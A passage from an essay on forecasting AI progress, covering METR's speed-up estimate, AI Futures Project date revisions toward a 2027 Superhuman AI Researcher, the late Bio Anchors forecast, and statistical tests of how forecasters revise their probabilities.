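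Another reason for caution is that including models from all developers lowers the figure from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have understated its models, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz also grants that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, though the internal models rule that out.

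Earlier in 2026, other analysts had explained faster progress without a feedback loop. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered a feedback loop at Anthropic but thought other explanations were more plausible. METR's comparison period includes the first year of reasoning models, so those models can't easily explain a further acceleration after October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause either, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for that.

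The shrinkage formula from the section on discounting also applies to surprising measurements. Suppose Kokotajlo's August model had a median of 1.3 for the AI-driven pace, an invented figure, and a 4% chance of at least 1.7. Those figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a log scale. If METR's estimate of 1.7 has a standard deviation of 0.25 on the same scale, which roughly fits its stated range, it gets a weight of 0.27 and the combined estimate is 1.4. Taking 1.7 as fact would give the August model no weight, though someone who distrusts that model, or trusts METR's hidden evidence, should end up closer to 1.7.

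### The new dates

In November all the authors forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August even Kokotajlo's median forecast for that milestone had been the end of 2028.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only simulated histories that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
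| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point of the benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that AI can keep improving itself through software alone | 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

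The agreement among the six methods is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because they rely on the same company's data from the same months. The earliest date is also the most fragile. Filtering Kokotajlo's version of the model for a result that had less than a 4% probability in it discards nearly all the simulated histories and leaves those with the most extreme settings. When the team also required a pace of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

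The authors acknowledge much of this. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, warned of possible modelling errors, and called their analysis of why the old model had failed highly preliminary. They don't expect any errors to undermine the main conclusions.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. The disagreement with a forecast that one will "probably" arrive in 2027 is much smaller than it may sound, because 45% and 55% fall on opposite sides of "probably".

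### Bio Anchors, a forecast that ran late

A discount assumes that forecasts are too early, but the most influential long-range AI forecast of the early 2020s seems to have been too late. It came from a 2020 report known as Bio Anchors, by Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. Bio Anchors estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI able to transform the world, using comparisons with the human brain, a human lifetime of learning and the whole of evolution. It then forecast when someone could afford that much computation, with a median of around 2050.

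The affordability forecast multiplied three trends: cheaper computing, larger budgets, and algorithms that need less computation for the same result. The largest error was in the third trend. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, but later estimates for language models put the halving time at about eight months. Over five years, algorithms become four times as efficient if the computation needed halves every two and a half years, and about 180 times as efficient if it halves every eight months.

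Suppose a milestone needs a million times today's effective compute (physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), and physical computing power for training grows threefold a year. With Cotra's halving time, effective compute grows 4-fold a year and the wait is ten years. With the faster halving time, it grows 8.5-fold a year and the wait is six and a half years, so this one wrong input gives a delay factor of 0.65.

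A lack of data is enough to explain Cotra's error. The only real study of algorithmic progress at the time, by two OpenAI researchers, covered image recognition and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate, but even 16 months would have been much too slow. A less charitable theory is that social pressure favoured a respectable date, and that she would have adjusted some other input if she had estimated faster algorithmic progress. Her 2022 revision, which moved the median to about 2040, did change several parts of the model, so she had some freedom in 2020. But theories about a forecaster's motives are hard to disprove.

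Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can give Bio Anchors a final score. But a reader in 2020 who cautiously multiplied the time to its median date by 1.5 would have moved that date from 2050 to 2065, and the evidence since then has pointed to earlier dates.

### Testing revisions before the outcome

Forecasters can fail a test long before AGI arrives. Someone who expects to raise a probability next month already has a reason to raise it today. A well-made forecast therefore has no predictable drift:

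E[p(next month)] = p(today)

The rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date, not to the median arrival date. Suppose a forecaster believes that a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. Until it arrives, the median is always 6.6 years away, so the median date moves a year later every year even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

Surveys of AI researchers look worse on this test. Sarma and colleagues note that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date moved 13 years earlier for machines that outperform people at every task and 48 years earlier for full automation of labour. They think the consistent shift across forecasting methods strengthens the evidence that AGI is closer. The shift may also mean that forecasters react too slowly, in which case their next revision will probably move the dates earlier again.

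The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin have a test for the size of revisions. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero once the answer is known. If a forecaster updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. This follows from the no-drift rule. If tomorrow's probability q averages p, then

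E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p² = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)]

Too much movement suggests that the forecaster overreacts to news, and too little suggests stubbornness.

The AI Futures authors have revised their forecasts often enough to try this informally.

| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2031 |
| July 2025 | | AGI in 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI at the end of 2030; Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 |
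| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder in November 2027 | Automated Coder in January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |

Both men moved their forecasts later in 2025 and earlier three times in 2026, so the forecasts did not drift in one direction over the whole period. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

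The size of the moves is more suspicious. Take Kokotajlo's probability that AI will match top experts at virtually everything by January 2029. It was 28% in early 2026. Rough readings of his other forecasts give 50% in April 2025, 45% in August 2026 and 65% in November. The movement is

0.22² + 0.17² + 0.20² ≈ 0.12

His uncertainty fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, so his probability has moved about five times as much as that drop would justify on average.

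That fits overreaction, but one forecast history can't establish it, because even a perfect forecaster will sometimes reverse direction after getting strong evidence for one side and then for the other. Much of the movement followed real news. In April, the AI Futures Project cited new time-horizon data and newly tested models. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

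Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint, that people who changed their minds in November had been too slow. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing fast internal progress for months. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Opus 5.5. If that evidence made the November revision predictable, the August forecasts fail the no-drift test.

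### When companies slow down on purpose

The August and November forecasts apply only if companies don't deliberately slow down, but OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their frontier work in late 2026. If no Superhuman AI Researcher exists at the end of 2027, the authors can say the condition failed, and nobody will know whether one would have existed without the pauses.

One solution is to cancel the forecast, as a prediction market refunds bets when a condition isn't met. This introduces a bias, because companies are most likely to pause when progress is alarmingly fast. Cancelling those forecasts would remove many of the cases in which the forecasters who expected fast progress were right.

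A grader could instead subtract the length of the pause. Suppose a forecast with a lead time of 14 months would have been exactly right, but a six-week pause delays the milestone by six weeks. The raw delay factor is 1.1 and the corrected one is 1. But holding up one training run for six weeks may delay the milestone by less than that if researchers keep working on smaller models, and the correction doesn't account for what a rival does in the meantime.

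It would be better for forecasters to publish an unconditional probability as well. If someone gives a 60% chance of arrival by a deadline at full speed, 20% with a slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown, the overall probability is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

Anyone can score the 48% forecast whatever the companies do. The conditional forecasts are still useful for deciding whether to slow down, as long as the forecaster says in advance how long a pause must be to count as substantial.

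A forecast can also help cause a slowdown that makes it impossible to score. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in the same post as their new dates. If companies pause in response, the forecast may look wrong even if it would have been right otherwise.

### Unequal costs

Preparing for AGI too early usually does less harm than preparing too late. This should affect what people do at a given probability, but it is no reason to change the probability itself.

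Preparing for AGI to arrive by some date is worthwhile on average when the chance of arrival by then is more than C / L, where C is the cost of preparing and L is the loss it would prevent if AGI did arrive. For a government that can spend 1 to avoid losing 20, the threshold is 5%. Stretching Kokotajlo's August forecast by a factor of 1.5 lowered the chance of Automated Coder by November 2027 from 50% to about 32%. Both figures are well above 5%, so the discount would not change the government's decision. A student deciding whether to abandon a long degree may have a threshold of 40%, in which case the same discount would change the student's decision.

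Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners already work this way, preparing for plausible and serious events without first agreeing on the odds. The RAND team recommends fixing in advance the signs that should prompt a rethink, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Mowshowitz adds that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

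A forecaster who believes 30% but reports 50% to get the government to act doesn't change the government's decision, because 30% was already far above its threshold for acting. But the student needed the true figure, and leaves the degree because of the inflated one.
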